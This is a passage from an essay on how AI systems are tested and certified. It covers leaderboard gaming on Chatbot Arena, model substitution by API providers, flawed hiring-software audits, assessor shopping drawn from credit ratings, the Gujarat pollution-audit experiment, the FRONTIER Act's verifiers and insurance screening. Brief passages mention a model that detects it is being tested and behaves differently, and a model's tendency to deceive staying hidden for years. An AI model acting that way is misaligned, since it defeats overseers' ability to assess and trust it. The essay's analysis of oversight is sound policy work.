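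In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They repeatedly collected contests from the site and found that some companies were testing many unreleased versions of a model under other names. A company could then publish the score of the version it preferred and withhold the rest. Meta tested 27 versions on the main leaderboard shortly before releasing Llama 4, and another 16 on a leaderboard for models that handle images. Google tested ten on the main leaderboard.

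Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose the scores of N versions are normally distributed around the same average, with standard deviation σ. The best score will then exceed the average by about 1.54σ when N is 10, 1.87σ when N is 20 and 2.25σ when N is 50. The advantage therefore depends mostly on σ, and the researchers and the site's operators assumed very different values for it.

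| Estimate | Versions tested | Gain in points | σ that would produce this gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, summary of their simulation | 10 | About 100 | 65 |
| Singh and colleagues, main text on the same simulation | 20 | About 50 | 27 |
| LMArena | 50 | About 11 | 5 |

The first two estimates cannot both be right, since testing more versions should not halve the gain. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the researchers chose the spread in their simulation arbitrarily. LMArena's own estimate assumes 3,000 votes, and chance alone would then give a σ of roughly six points, so LMArena seems to have estimated how much a company gains from luck. It adds that this gain disappears as people keep voting after the release, and that any larger gain must come from a better model.

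Singh and colleagues also ran a real test by entering two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that a gap of this size is within the margin of error. It is, but a company that picks the best of many scores benefits from this error until enough new votes arrive. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, a gap that is harder to explain by chance.

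The more lasting problem is that a version can be better at winning votes without being better at anything else. Companies receive the questions visitors put to their models, and Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, it won 49.9% of its contests on a related test, compared with 23.5% for a model trained without Arena data, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that the related test has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the size of the effect on the real leaderboard, but it shows that a model can improve at a test much more than at the tasks the test is supposed to represent.

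The paper acknowledges that several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. LMArena says that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that the testing was open to everyone, and that it had helped Cohere test nine such models in 2025. Singh and colleagues found no academic laboratory that had tested models this way, so some developers may not have known they could.

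The researchers proposed that the site publish every score, including those of unreleased versions, and limit each company to perhaps three versions at a time. If a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, LMArena preferred to label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes. New votes remove the benefit of luck but, unlike publishing every score, they don't show how hard a company searched for a version that voters would like.

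A company can prepare for a known test in good faith and still get a misleading score. Statisticians call this problem overfitting. Suppose an assessor tries 200 standard attacks on the refund agent, and 40 succeed. The assessor sends the company a list of the 40, and the engineers fix them all, as a responsible company should. The agent now passes every test. But if the fixes stop only half of the unfamiliar attacks that would have worked before, 10% of new attacks will still succeed.

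Assessors can remedy honest overfitting by using new tests that the company has not seen. An agent that falls for 10% of new attacks has almost no chance of resisting 200 of them in a row, so the assessor would discover the problem without having to prove that anyone meant to deceive. But new tests cost money and make it harder to compare this year's results with last year's.

Preventing deliberate gaming also requires rules for the company's conduct. Passing even a new test is weak evidence of safety if the company can keep retaking it, so the assessor needs a record of every attempt. The company must also face a penalty if it conceals an attempt or trains its system on questions it promised not to use.

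### Showing the assessor a different system

In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on Chatbot Arena, which puzzled users who found it worse than models ranked below it. The news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* cites a possible explanation from TechCrunch, that Meta had entered a slightly different version "optimized for conversationality". Users noticed the mismatch only because they could try the public model. The site could have prevented the mismatch by ranking only the public version.

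Buyers have more trouble noticing a model substitution when a company sells access to someone else's model over the internet, because they receive only the model's text. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) defines model substitution as using a different model from the one advertised, intentionally or not. A provider may substitute a smaller model because it costs less to run.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared answers from 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 with answers from the original models, which Meta publishes. For 11 of the services, the answers differed by more than chance would explain. Some of these providers may have compressed the model to save money or adjusted it to add a feature, so the differences don't prove that all 11 were cheating. But an assessor who had tested Meta's original would have tested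 something different from what those services' customers received.

Less official sellers present a greater risk. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined 17 "shadow APIs", services that claim to provide indirect access to well-known models, often for people who cannot afford the official service or live where it is unavailable. It found that these services frequently did worse than the official ones in tests of usefulness and safety. A company that built its refund agent on such a service could unknowingly name the wrong model on its certificate application.

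A provider can also use a cheaper model for only some of its customers' requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for this. The tester runs its own copy of the advertised model and calculates how unlikely each answer would be for that model. An honest provider's settings, such as how much randomness it allows, tend to make all the answers more or less likely together, so the test corrects for this shift and then counts the answers that are still very unlikely for the advertised model.

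The developers simulated providers that sent 10% of requests to another model. With 200 requests, the test detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 setups. It wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services no more than 6.9% of the time, and the requests cost less than 16 cents per check. The developers also adapted Gao and colleagues' method to tolerate honest differences in settings, and the adapted version detected no substitution at the 10% rate. This result warrants some caution because the developers were evaluating their company's own product against a rival method.

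*API-TAIL* can also miss a substitution. In one setup, it failed completely, even with 400 requests, when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, as served by that model's own developer. An old release is an obvious choice for a provider that wants to save money quietly. The test also requires a copy of the advertised model, which outsiders do not have for GPT, Claude or Gemini. Technical proofs of a model's identity might eventually solve that problem.

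For most products, an assessor can more simply buy the product through an account the deployer does not recognize and repeat some of the tests. If the refund agent refuses impostors in the test account but pays them in the live shop, the assessor has found the problem without knowing which model the agent uses.

Some Local Law 144 audits had even less connection with the software in use. An auditor may use "test data" when an employer has too little data on real applicants, and 16% of the reports relied on it. Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which a random number generator had produced the applicants' scores, and others that used data in which every group had the same selection rate. Random scores will show little bias however biased the software is. Even audits that used real applicants' data could pool it from several employers, and readers often couldn't tell how much, if any,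 came from the employer that had posted the audit. Gerchick and colleagues discovered these practices by reading the reports. A rule requiring auditors to state the source of their data, including the employer's share, would have revealed them much faster.

A deployer can also mislead an assessor without meaning to if its model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. Anthropic acknowledged this problem in its 2026 risk report.

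### Changing the system after the certificate

An employer in New York can rely on an audit for a year, and its supplier may update the software in that time. When Gerchick and colleagues tried to compare audits from 2023 and 2024, the reports did not give version numbers or other details that would show whether the software had changed. If a group's ratio had fallen, the cause might have been new software, different applicants or a different choice of data. Some of the 2024 audits seemed to use data from the same period as the 2023 audits.

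Some employers and auditors also erased old reports by posting new ones at the same web address. The researchers could compare the two years only because they had saved copies, and they had to drop one report because it vanished before they had saved it properly. They found a successor for only 13 of the 25 reports they had for 2023.

None of this proves that anyone waited for a clean audit and then made the software worse. Few such cases are documented, partly because few certificates record enough detail to reveal one. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that each audit identify the version of the software it covers and that a public agency keep all the reports permanently. A buyer could then at least check whether the certified version was still in use.

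Deployers of AI agents would also have to report changes to the model, its instructions and the tools it can use. If a company changes its agent at a random time between yearly assessments, the new version will run for six months on average before an assessor sees it. Quarterly assessments cut this to about six weeks. But the refund company may edit its agent's instructions every week, and nobody would pay for a full assessment each time. Someone has to decide which changes are important enough to assess, and the company usually knows about them first.

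An assessor can depend less on the company's judgement by running a small number of secret tests, such as 100, every week through an ordinary customer account. If an update raises the agent's failure rate on these tests to 5%, one week of testing has a 99% chance of catching at least one failure. If the rate rises to only 0.5%, the chance is 39% after one week and 87% after four, provided the company does not change the agent again during that time.

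## Does it matter who chooses and pays the certifier?

A deployer usually chooses and pays its own assessor. The refund company could approach several assessors, hire the one that seems most lenient and never mention the others. This assessor shopping is hard to observe in AI because companies rarely say whom they turned down. Economists have studied it for much longer in credit ratings, the grades that agencies such as Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch give to debt. The borrower that issues a bond generally picks and pays the agencies, and investors rely on the grades.

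### How honest raters produce inflated ratings

Ratings shopping can inflate ratings even if every agency is honest. The economists Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp model how this happens in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009). In their model, agencies give their honest opinions, but with random errors, and the issuer chooses which opinions investors see.

Suppose a bond deserves a score of 70. Three raters examine it separately, and each is equally likely to give it 60, 70 or 80, so each is right on average. The issuer sees all three scores and publishes only the best. Of the 27 equally likely combinations, 19 contain at least one 80, seven have 70 as their highest score, and one consists of three 60s. The average published score is therefore

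(19 × 80 + 7 × 70 + 1 × 60) / 27 ≈ 76.7.

The rating is almost seven points too high, even though every rater was honest. With two raters the average would be 74.4, and with five it would be 78.6, so adding honest competitors makes the inflation worse. Inflation also grows when raters disagree more. If each rater were equally likely to give 50, 70 or 90, the average published score would be 83.3. Skreta and Veldkamp explained rating inflation before the 2008 financial crisis this way. Issuers of simple bonds gained almost nothing by shopping for ratings because raters had little room to disagree, but newer and more complicated securities made shopping worthwhile.

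An investor who knew that the issuer had consulted three raters could correct for the bias, but would still see only one of the three opinions. The model assumes that investors don't make this correction, and in practice they may not know how many raters the issuer asked.

The same thing can happen with a pass/fail certificate. Suppose that 70% of refund agents are safe, and that an honest assessor passes 90% of safe agents and 20% of unsafe ones. If every company goes to one assessor, about 9% of certified agents are unsafe. If every company can try three assessors and show only a pass, nearly all the safe agents get certified, but so do 49% of the unsafe ones (1 − 0.8<sup>3</sup>), and the share of certified agents that are unsafe rises to about 17%.

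AI assessors probably disagree more than bond raters do, because they have fewer settled methods. That would make shopping for a favorable assessment more profitable for AI deployers than shopping for a favorable rating was for most bond issuers.

### Raters who want to be hired again

Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro studied a less innocent mechanism in *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012). Their raters know when a product is bad and can choose to call it good. A rater that does so keeps the client's business but risks its reputation if the product fails. It will inflate the rating when

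F > q × R,

where F is the income it would lose by being honest, q is the chance that someone will expose the inflated rating, and R is what its reputation is worth.

Suppose an assessor expects $200,000 in fees from the refund company over the next few years and values its own reputation at $2 million. If a false pass has a 5% chance of being discovered, the assessor expects to lose $100,000 by granting it. That is less than the fees, so it grants the pass. At a 15% chance, the expected loss is $300,000, and the assessor does better to refuse. Bolton and colleagues found that raters are more tempted to inflate ratings in boom times, when few products fail and many investors trust ratings without checking. Competition can again make the problem worse, because a client who dislikes an honest assessment can go to another assessor.

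Lizzeri's more hopeful result, that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure, assumes that certifiers announce a disclosure rule and stick to it. The raters in *The Credit Ratings Game* can't make that commitment.

Rating agencies long argued that reputation would keep them honest, since nobody pays for a rating that investors ignore. The financial crisis partly supports this argument, because their ratings of ordinary company bonds held up far better than their ratings of complicated mortgage debt. Jérôme Mathis, James McAndrews and Jean-Charles Rochet concluded in *Rating the Raters* (2009) that reputation keeps an agency honest only if a large enough part of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. An agency that earns most of its money from one lucrative line of business may profit more by inflating its ratings, even if this damages its reputation.

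Reputation also depends on people noticing failures. An assessor that wrongly passes the refund agent may hear about it within months, because the retailer can count the missing money. Catastrophes are much rarer. If an assessor approves five laboratories without inspecting them, and each has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, there is a 61% chance (0.99<sup>50</sup>) that none of them will cause one in ten years.

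### What happened when issuers paid

Investors used to pay rating agencies. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and S&P followed in 1974, so for a few years issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While investors still paid S&P, its ratings were lower on average than Moody's. Once issuers paid both agencies, S&P's ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

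Comparing ratings of the same bond rules out the possibility that bonds became safer. The ratings rose only for bonds that promised higher fees or had weaker credit, where a conflict of interest would have the most effect. This makes it less likely that S&P changed its methods in 1974 for some unrelated reason. The higher ratings may still have been accurate, because S&P may have been too strict before.

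The evidence on competition is more divided. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn studied Fitch's growth from a minor agency into a serious rival to Moody's and S&P. Fitch won more business in some industries than in others, so they could compare how the two older agencies behaved under different levels of competition. Where competition increased more, the older agencies' ratings went up, corresponded less closely to the interest rates investors demanded, and became worse at predicting default.

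However, Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that differed in other ways. In 2015, Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang accounted for lasting differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. It is therefore uncertain whether competition inflated ordinary corporate ratings.

The clearest signs of inflated ratings come from collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which pool many debts and divide the income into slices. Investors in the top slice get paid first, so a rating agency may give it the highest grade, AAA, even if the debts underneath are risky. The bigger the AAA slice, the more the issuer earns. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012), John Griffin and Dragon Yongjun Tang examined data on 916 CDOs and found that a leading agency had often allowed a bigger AAA slice than its own main model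 supported.

An analyst may have good reasons to overrule a model, but the adjustments were largest where the model allowed the smallest AAA slices, and the CDOs with the largest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's default-rate standard for AA, the next grade down. After accounting for both the adjustments and the looser default-rate standard, Griffin and Tang calculated that the average AAA slice had only enough protection for a BBB rating, near the bottom of investment grade.

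Charging the people who rely on a rating may not prevent inflated ratings, because they may also want the rating to be high. American insurers must hold more capital against riskier bonds, so a generous rating saves them money. Many of their newer investments have private ratings, which the public never sees. Using data from 2023, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents the state regulators, compared about a hundred of these ratings with its own analysts' assessments. The private ratings were nearly three notches higher on average.

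The figure needs some caution because the association withdrew that report in 2025 for further editing, and its analysts may be too strict. Only years of default records could show who was right. But the regulators took the problem seriously enough to change the rules. Since January 2026, the association's analysts have been able to challenge ratings that differ from their own by three notches or more.

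Those who ask for AI certificates may also not care whether they are accurate. In DeepDelver's account, many customers never opened the SOC 2 reports they had asked for. A retailer that needs a certificate only to satisfy its own purchasing department has no reason to pay for a strict assessor and may prefer a lenient one. Changing who pays helps most when the new payer would lose money if the assessment were wrong.

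*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), by Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill, analysed nearly 17,000 inspections of factories that supply Western brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when the same individual had audited the factory before. These are correlations, and factories that pay for their own audits may differ from the rest. The finding about repeat auditors is awkward for frontier AI, because an assessor may need months inside a laboratory to understand what it is assessing.

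### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Most of this evidence comes from comparing markets that differed in several ways at once, but a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a reform directly. Gujarat requires many industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution every year and report to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid these auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, and described the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

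For two years, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to the plants in the reformed group instead of letting the plants choose. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee that was higher than plants usually paid. Engineers from independent technical colleges then revisited a random sample of the plants and repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings agreed with the engineers' measurements.

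Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while independent measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the reformed system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it was really above it.

Some auditing firms worked in both groups of plants. They reported more truthfully in the reformed group but not in the other, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The firms already knew how to measure pollution, but their clients had been paying them to misreport it.

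Plants in the reformed group responded by cutting their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other group, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters. The average effect was moderate, but few studies of auditing show any effect on the harm that audits are meant to prevent.

The experiment tested random assignment, central payment, the higher fee and the back-checks only as a bundle, so any one of them might have produced most of the effect. Back-checks alone might have been enough if auditors mainly feared exposure, or they might have achieved little if plants could still fire auditors for honest reports. Accuracy pay started a year later, but comparing the two years can't isolate its effect, because auditors and plants were also getting used to the new system. A government that copied only the cheapest part could not count on the same results.

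Two conditions that held in Gujarat may also be missing in AI. First, a second engineer could put a probe in the same chimney and get a comparable number. An assessor could likewise repeat the tests on the refund agent, but METR and Anthropic have disagreed about how to tell whether a model has crossed a warning threshold, and a back-check can't catch a false reading if there is no agreed way to measure. Second, the regulator could punish plants that broke the limit, so an honest report had consequences, while an AI company that fails a voluntary audit may face none.

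### Licensed verifiers

Under the White House accord, each AI company hires its own auditor. Congress has considered something stricter. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would require outside audits of the largest AI developers and create a class of licensed assessors called independent verification organizations (IVOs). In September the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organization, proposed going further in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). It would take the choice of auditor away from the company. Of these proposals, the clearinghouse is much the closest to what Gujarat tested:

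| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Who checks the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | A lottery | A central fund | Independent engineers, who repeated some readings |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | The developer | The developer | The bill provides for no routine second audit |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | The developer, among licensed IVOs | The developer | A federal official, who grants licences and can order more assessments |
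| Proposed clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Industry, through fees | The clearinghouse, which accredits auditors |

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a longer draft from June, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Its requirements depend on a developer's size. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a "large" developer as one with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Such a developer would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own published safety framework. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also need an IVO to judge whether the framework is good enough.

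A company could pass the annual audit by following a weak framework perfectly, and only the IVO would have to point out that the framework was weak.

For the annual audit, the bill forbids a developer and its auditor to have a financial interest in each other, and it forbids payment that depends on the result. These rules ban crude bribes, but auditors still have the motive that Bolton and colleagues described, because a disappointed client can hire someone else next year. For IVOs, the bill leaves the details of conflicts of interest to later regulations. An IVO would also have to show its independence from the AI industry while depending on a handful of AI companies for its fees.

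A company could most easily shop for a favourable IVO if licensed IVOs honestly disagreed with one another, and parts of the bill leave room for disagreement. Each applicant for a licence proposes its own benchmarks and methods. Once licensed, the IVO must decide whether a company has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk. Two careful assessors could easily disagree, since one may expect greater benefits from AI-designed medicines than the other. The government would set minimum requirements for assessments, and strict requirements would narrow the range of conclusions a company could shop for.

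Other provisions would make it harder to hide an unwelcome result. An IVO would report at least every six months and send each report to the company and the government at the same time. The report would have to describe any important limit on the IVO's access. The government could also order an extra assessment to reproduce an earlier finding, which resembles Gujarat's back-checks. The bill does not require a different IVO to do this, and an IVO that repeats its own assessment is likely to make the same mistakes.

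In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) called the bill a meaningful step but argued that oversight starts too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time. An auditor who arrives after a release has to trust the company's later account of why it went ahead.

The most controversial provision protects the assessors. If a model assessed by a licensed IVO causes a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO only for death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. An IVO that followed the rules could not lose such a case. An insurer, by contrast, has to pay when it misjudges a client. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, warned in September that badly designed assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. Giving IVOs near-immunity strengthens this worry.

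The argument for limiting liability is that nobody competent would take the job without some protection. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A small nonprofit could not survive a single lawsuit of that size. But Congress could have chosen something between full liability and almost none, such as making a negligent IVO liable for up to a few times its annual fees.

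Expertise is scarce too, so the bill lets IVOs subcontract specialized work. The requirement would start only a year after the government has licensed an IVO with the capacity to accept a client. Congress's auditors would report every year on how many IVOs exist and how independent they are. If there were very few IVOs, clients could shop around less, but the government would hesitate to revoke a licence if no one else could take over the work.

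The bill would also stop states from adding their own audit requirements for frontier developers. The sponsors' summary lists the Illinois law requiring annual audits as one of the bill's targets. A single national standard would spare companies from conflicting audits, but if the federal system turned out to be lenient, no state could impose a stricter one.

OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026). That support is weak evidence either way, because a company that was confident of its safety and one that expected a friendly auditor would both have reason to back the bill. LegiScan's page on the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House sent the bill to two committees on 23 July. By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according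 to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

### Taking the choice away from the company

The Federation of American Scientists objects that AI safety claims still rest on tests by the companies themselves or by assessors they choose. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each job. An auditor would therefore not lose its next contract for finding serious problems at a company.

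Random assignment could send the wrong specialist, such as an expert in cyberattacks who may be unable to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The clearinghouse could avoid this by holding a separate lottery for each specialty. A lottery between even two qualified firms would remove most of the reward for leniency, though it would not help where only one firm is qualified. Frequent rotation would also lose what an assessor learns about a laboratory. A fixed term of perhaps three years, with no chance of renewal, would let an assessor build up that knowledge without depending on the client's goodwill.

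A more serious weakness is that participation is optional. If the clearinghouse assigned strict auditors, companies with something to hide would stay out and keep hiring their own. Buyers could treat a refusal to join as a bad sign, but some companies would have innocent reasons, such as the cost, just as some do for not publishing their test results. The reform in Gujarat worked, but it applied to plants that the law already required to have an audit. The fees have the same defect, because only the careful companies that joined would pay for the system.

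Companies and politicians might also try to influence the clearinghouse instead of the auditors. The proposal argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies more exposed to partisan pressure, and it presents oversight of private auditors as a way for government to keep a useful role. But the government would also control the clearinghouse. The clearinghouse could best protect itself by leaving few decisions to anyone's judgement. A public lottery and a published fee schedule are harder to influence than an official's choice, though officials would still decide who may enter the lottery.

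### Accrediting the assessors

Britain has so far let companies choose their own assessors and concentrated on improving the quality of those assessors. In its roadmap, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology hopes that the country's AI assurance industry, which contributed about £1 billion to the economy in 2024, will contribute over £18.8 billion by 2035. Such fast growth would attract many new firms, and buyers would have trouble telling the good ones from the bad. The government plans to bring industry and professional bodies together to draft a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for assessors, which could later support a formal professional qualification. Accrediting firms is harder while the standards for their work are unsettled.

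Accreditation shows that an assessor is competent, but a competent assessor can still want to please its client. The big credit-rating agencies had official recognition from American regulators when they gave top grades to bad mortgage debt, and the auditors in Gujarat could measure pollution accurately when someone was checking their work. A strict entry requirement also protects the firms that already meet it from competition. If accreditation cost £500,000, a university group with the best test for one kind of failure might not apply.

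Even so, the quality of randomly assigned audits depends on the firms in the pool, so accreditation has to come before random assignment. A regulator can also revoke accreditation. If Delve's auditors signed reports for work that nobody had done, as DeepDelver alleges, an accrediting body could have protected later customers by striking them off, provided it found out.

### Government auditors

Some assessments may be too sensitive to give to private firms. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine systems for auditing risky industries. Governments did more of the auditing themselves when the potential harm to outsiders was great, the risks were uncertain, checking was expensive and the information was sensitive. In aviation, public officials help design the audits, collect evidence and judge it. For radio equipment, private firms collect and judge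 the evidence, and the government only supervises the firms.

Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of AI models. These include white-box tests, in which the examiner can inspect a model's inner workings, and grey-box tests, which give partial access. Private firms under public supervision could review a company's management and security and run black-box tests, in which the examiner sees only a model's answers. On this view, a private firm could test the refund agent, while government staff would test whether a frontier model could help build weapons.

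The study describes how governments divide the work, but it doesn't measure whether this improves safety. Aviation may rely on public auditors because they are better, or because governments took on the job early and kept it. The argument for public auditors is still reasonable where secrets are involved, because a government already employs people with security clearances and doesn't depend on the laboratory for future business.

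Staffing is the main difficulty with public auditors. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of employees, as in nuclear safety. If 300 staff cost $300,000 each, the total would be a manageable $90 million a year, less than 3% of what a single "very large" developer under the FRONTIER Act spends on AI. The paper suggests funding public auditors through a mixture of taxes and industry fees. But AI companies can pay specialists far more than a government can, and a government salary scale may not allow $300,000. An examiner who hopes to work for an AI company later may also go easy on it.

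Secrecy can also hide a public auditor's failures. Under the FRONTIER Act, IVO reports that reach the government would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, although companies would have to publish redacted versions. A government that wants its country's AI companies to win may be slow to publish bad news about them. To guard against this, it could let outside experts read a sample of its assessments in confidence and say publicly whether they agree.

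### Paying auditors to find faults

*Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) uses a mathematical model to argue that if auditors go easy on clients because clients pay them, a government couldn't fix this by paying auditors for every fault they find. Auditors in the model choose to be thorough or careless. Being thorough costs one unit more and gives a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company, while a careless auditor catches none. Companies can see which kind of auditor they have before they decide how to behave. The government can't tell thorough auditors from careless ones, so it can reward them only for results.

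An auditor could earn 1.2 units either as a bounty for each unsafe company it catches or as a payment that every auditor receives but must return if it misses an unsafe company.

| Payment | Auditor | Profit if companies behave safely only under a thorough auditor | Profit if companies are always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty | Thorough | −1 | −0.28 |
| Bounty | Careless | 0 | 0 |
| Returnable payment | Thorough | 0.2 | −0.57 |
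| Returnable payment | Careless | 0 | 0 |

A thorough auditor deters its clients from misbehaving, so it never collects the bounty for catching them. It would do better to be careless, and then its clients could be unsafe again. Raising the bounty doesn't help, because the thorough auditor still wouldn't collect it. With the returnable payment, the thorough auditor keeps its 1.2 units because its clients behave, and ends up 0.2 units ahead, while the careless auditor has to repay the money.

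The payment has to be large enough to cover the extra cost of thoroughness. If careless auditors sometimes get lucky, it must be larger still. Write p for a careless auditor's chance of catching an unsafe company. In the model two companies compete, and an auditor must catch both if both are unsafe, so the payment must exceed

1 / (1 − p<sup>2</sup>).

When p is zero, anything above 1 will do. When p is 50%, the payment must exceed about 1.33.

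The last column of the table shows a limit of the scheme. If companies are unsafe whatever the auditor does, even a thorough auditor will often miss an unsafe one and lose its payment, so being thorough isn't profitable. A much larger payment would fix this, but it would also keep auditing strict where the risks are low, which would slow down harmless products. Bova also found that the benefits shrink when there are only ten AI companies instead of fifty, and there are fewer than ten leading frontier laboratories.

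The hardest part of the scheme is that the government must discover what auditors missed. A model's tendency to deceive might not show up for years, and until then every auditor would keep its payment. The government would need to check audits itself or have a good system for reporting incidents.

The FRONTIER Act moved towards a returnable payment between June and July, with an IVO's licence at stake instead of money. The June draft, called the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, would have required the government to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. An IVO could have lost its licence even if it had warned the company and been ignored. The July bill spares an IVO that identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the company didn't carry out. This is fairer and gives IVOs a reason to speak up. It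 may also tempt them to protect themselves by listing every conceivable problem, which would make the serious warnings harder to notice.

Bounties could still work if auditors always had something to find. A regulator could arrange for a company to hide a few known faults in its test system or records and pay the auditor for each one found. For example, the refund company could add ten approvals that lacked the required signature. An auditor who found nine probably read the records carefully, while one who found none and reported that everything was in order would have to explain why. The company would have to keep the faults secret, and auditors might learn to recognize hidden faults and look only for those. Gujarat's accuracy pay didn't require hidden faults, because an auditor could earn it by correctly reporting that a plant was clean.

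## What does insurance reveal about hidden risk?

Unlike a hired auditor, an insurer that misjudges a client has to pay the client's claims, which gives it a reason to look for hidden risk. Its decisions may also help others. A retailer, for example, could ask whether an insurer was willing to cover the refund company, for how much and on what terms.

Insurers have several ways to deal with what they cannot see. On the application form, they ask the company what its agent can do, who checks large refunds and what has gone wrong before. If the company lies about something important, the insurer may be able to cancel the policy and refuse to pay. The insurer can check the answers with an inspection, but that costs money. A deductible, the part of each loss that the company pays itself, gives the company a reason to stay careful after buying the policy. An exclusion removes some losses from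 the policy, often because the insurer doesn't know how to price them.

### Letting buyers sort themselves

Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz showed in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (1976) that an insurer can also learn about customers from the policies they pick. Suppose a serious failure of a refund agent costs its maker $500,000, and the chance of one each year is 2% for a safe agent and 10% for an unsafe one. The insurer can't tell which agents are safe, so it offers every company the same two policies. The full policy covers the whole loss for $50,000 a year, and the small policy covers $150,000 of it for $3,000 a year. Companies dislike risk, so they treat each dollar of expected uninsured loss as a $1.50 cost.

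| Choice | Yearly burden on a safe company | Yearly burden on an unsafe company |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $15,000 | $75,000 |
| Small policy | $13,500 | $55,500 |
| Full policy | $50,000 | $50,000 |

Safe companies choose partial coverage and unsafe companies choose full coverage. Each premium equals the expected claims of the companies that pay it, so the insurer breaks even without inspecting any of them.

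The safe companies lose out under this arrangement because they have to carry $350,000 of the loss themselves. The insurer can't offer them much more cover at their low price, because the unsafe companies would switch to the small policy if it covered more than about $192,000. Rothschild and Stiglitz also found that such a menu can collapse when nearly everyone is safe. In this example, if more than about 91% of companies were safe, a rival could attract every company with full cover at a single price. That offer would not last either, since another insurer could win the safe companies with slightly less cover for less money.

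A menu of insurance policies can reveal only what buyers know about their own risk. A company that wrongly believes its agent is safe will pick a policy with less coverage and a large deductible. A retailer who sees that deductible can correctly infer that the company is confident, but will be mistaken if it concludes that the agent is safe.

### Do riskier customers buy more cover?

If customers know something about their own risk that the insurer doesn't, those who buy more cover should also claim more. Economists can therefore test for hidden information by comparing cover with claims among customers who look alike to the insurer. A link between fast cars and accidents isn't hidden information, because insurers already charge more for fast cars. Moral hazard would also lead customers with more cover to claim more.

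In *Testing for Asymmetric Information in Insurance Markets* (2000), Pierre-André Chiappori and Bernard Salanié looked for a correlation between cover and accidents among young French drivers and found none. Maliar and Salanié (2024), in *Testing for Asymmetric Information in Insurance with Deep Learning*, reanalysed the same data with neural networks, which can detect more complicated patterns. They used data on 6,333 drivers who had held a licence for a year at most. Of those with only the compulsory cover for harm to others, 7.6% made a claim for an accident that was their fault, compared with 5.7% of those who had also insured their own cars. But the two groups differed in age, car and much else. After accounting for what the insurers knew, they still found a correlation close to zero.

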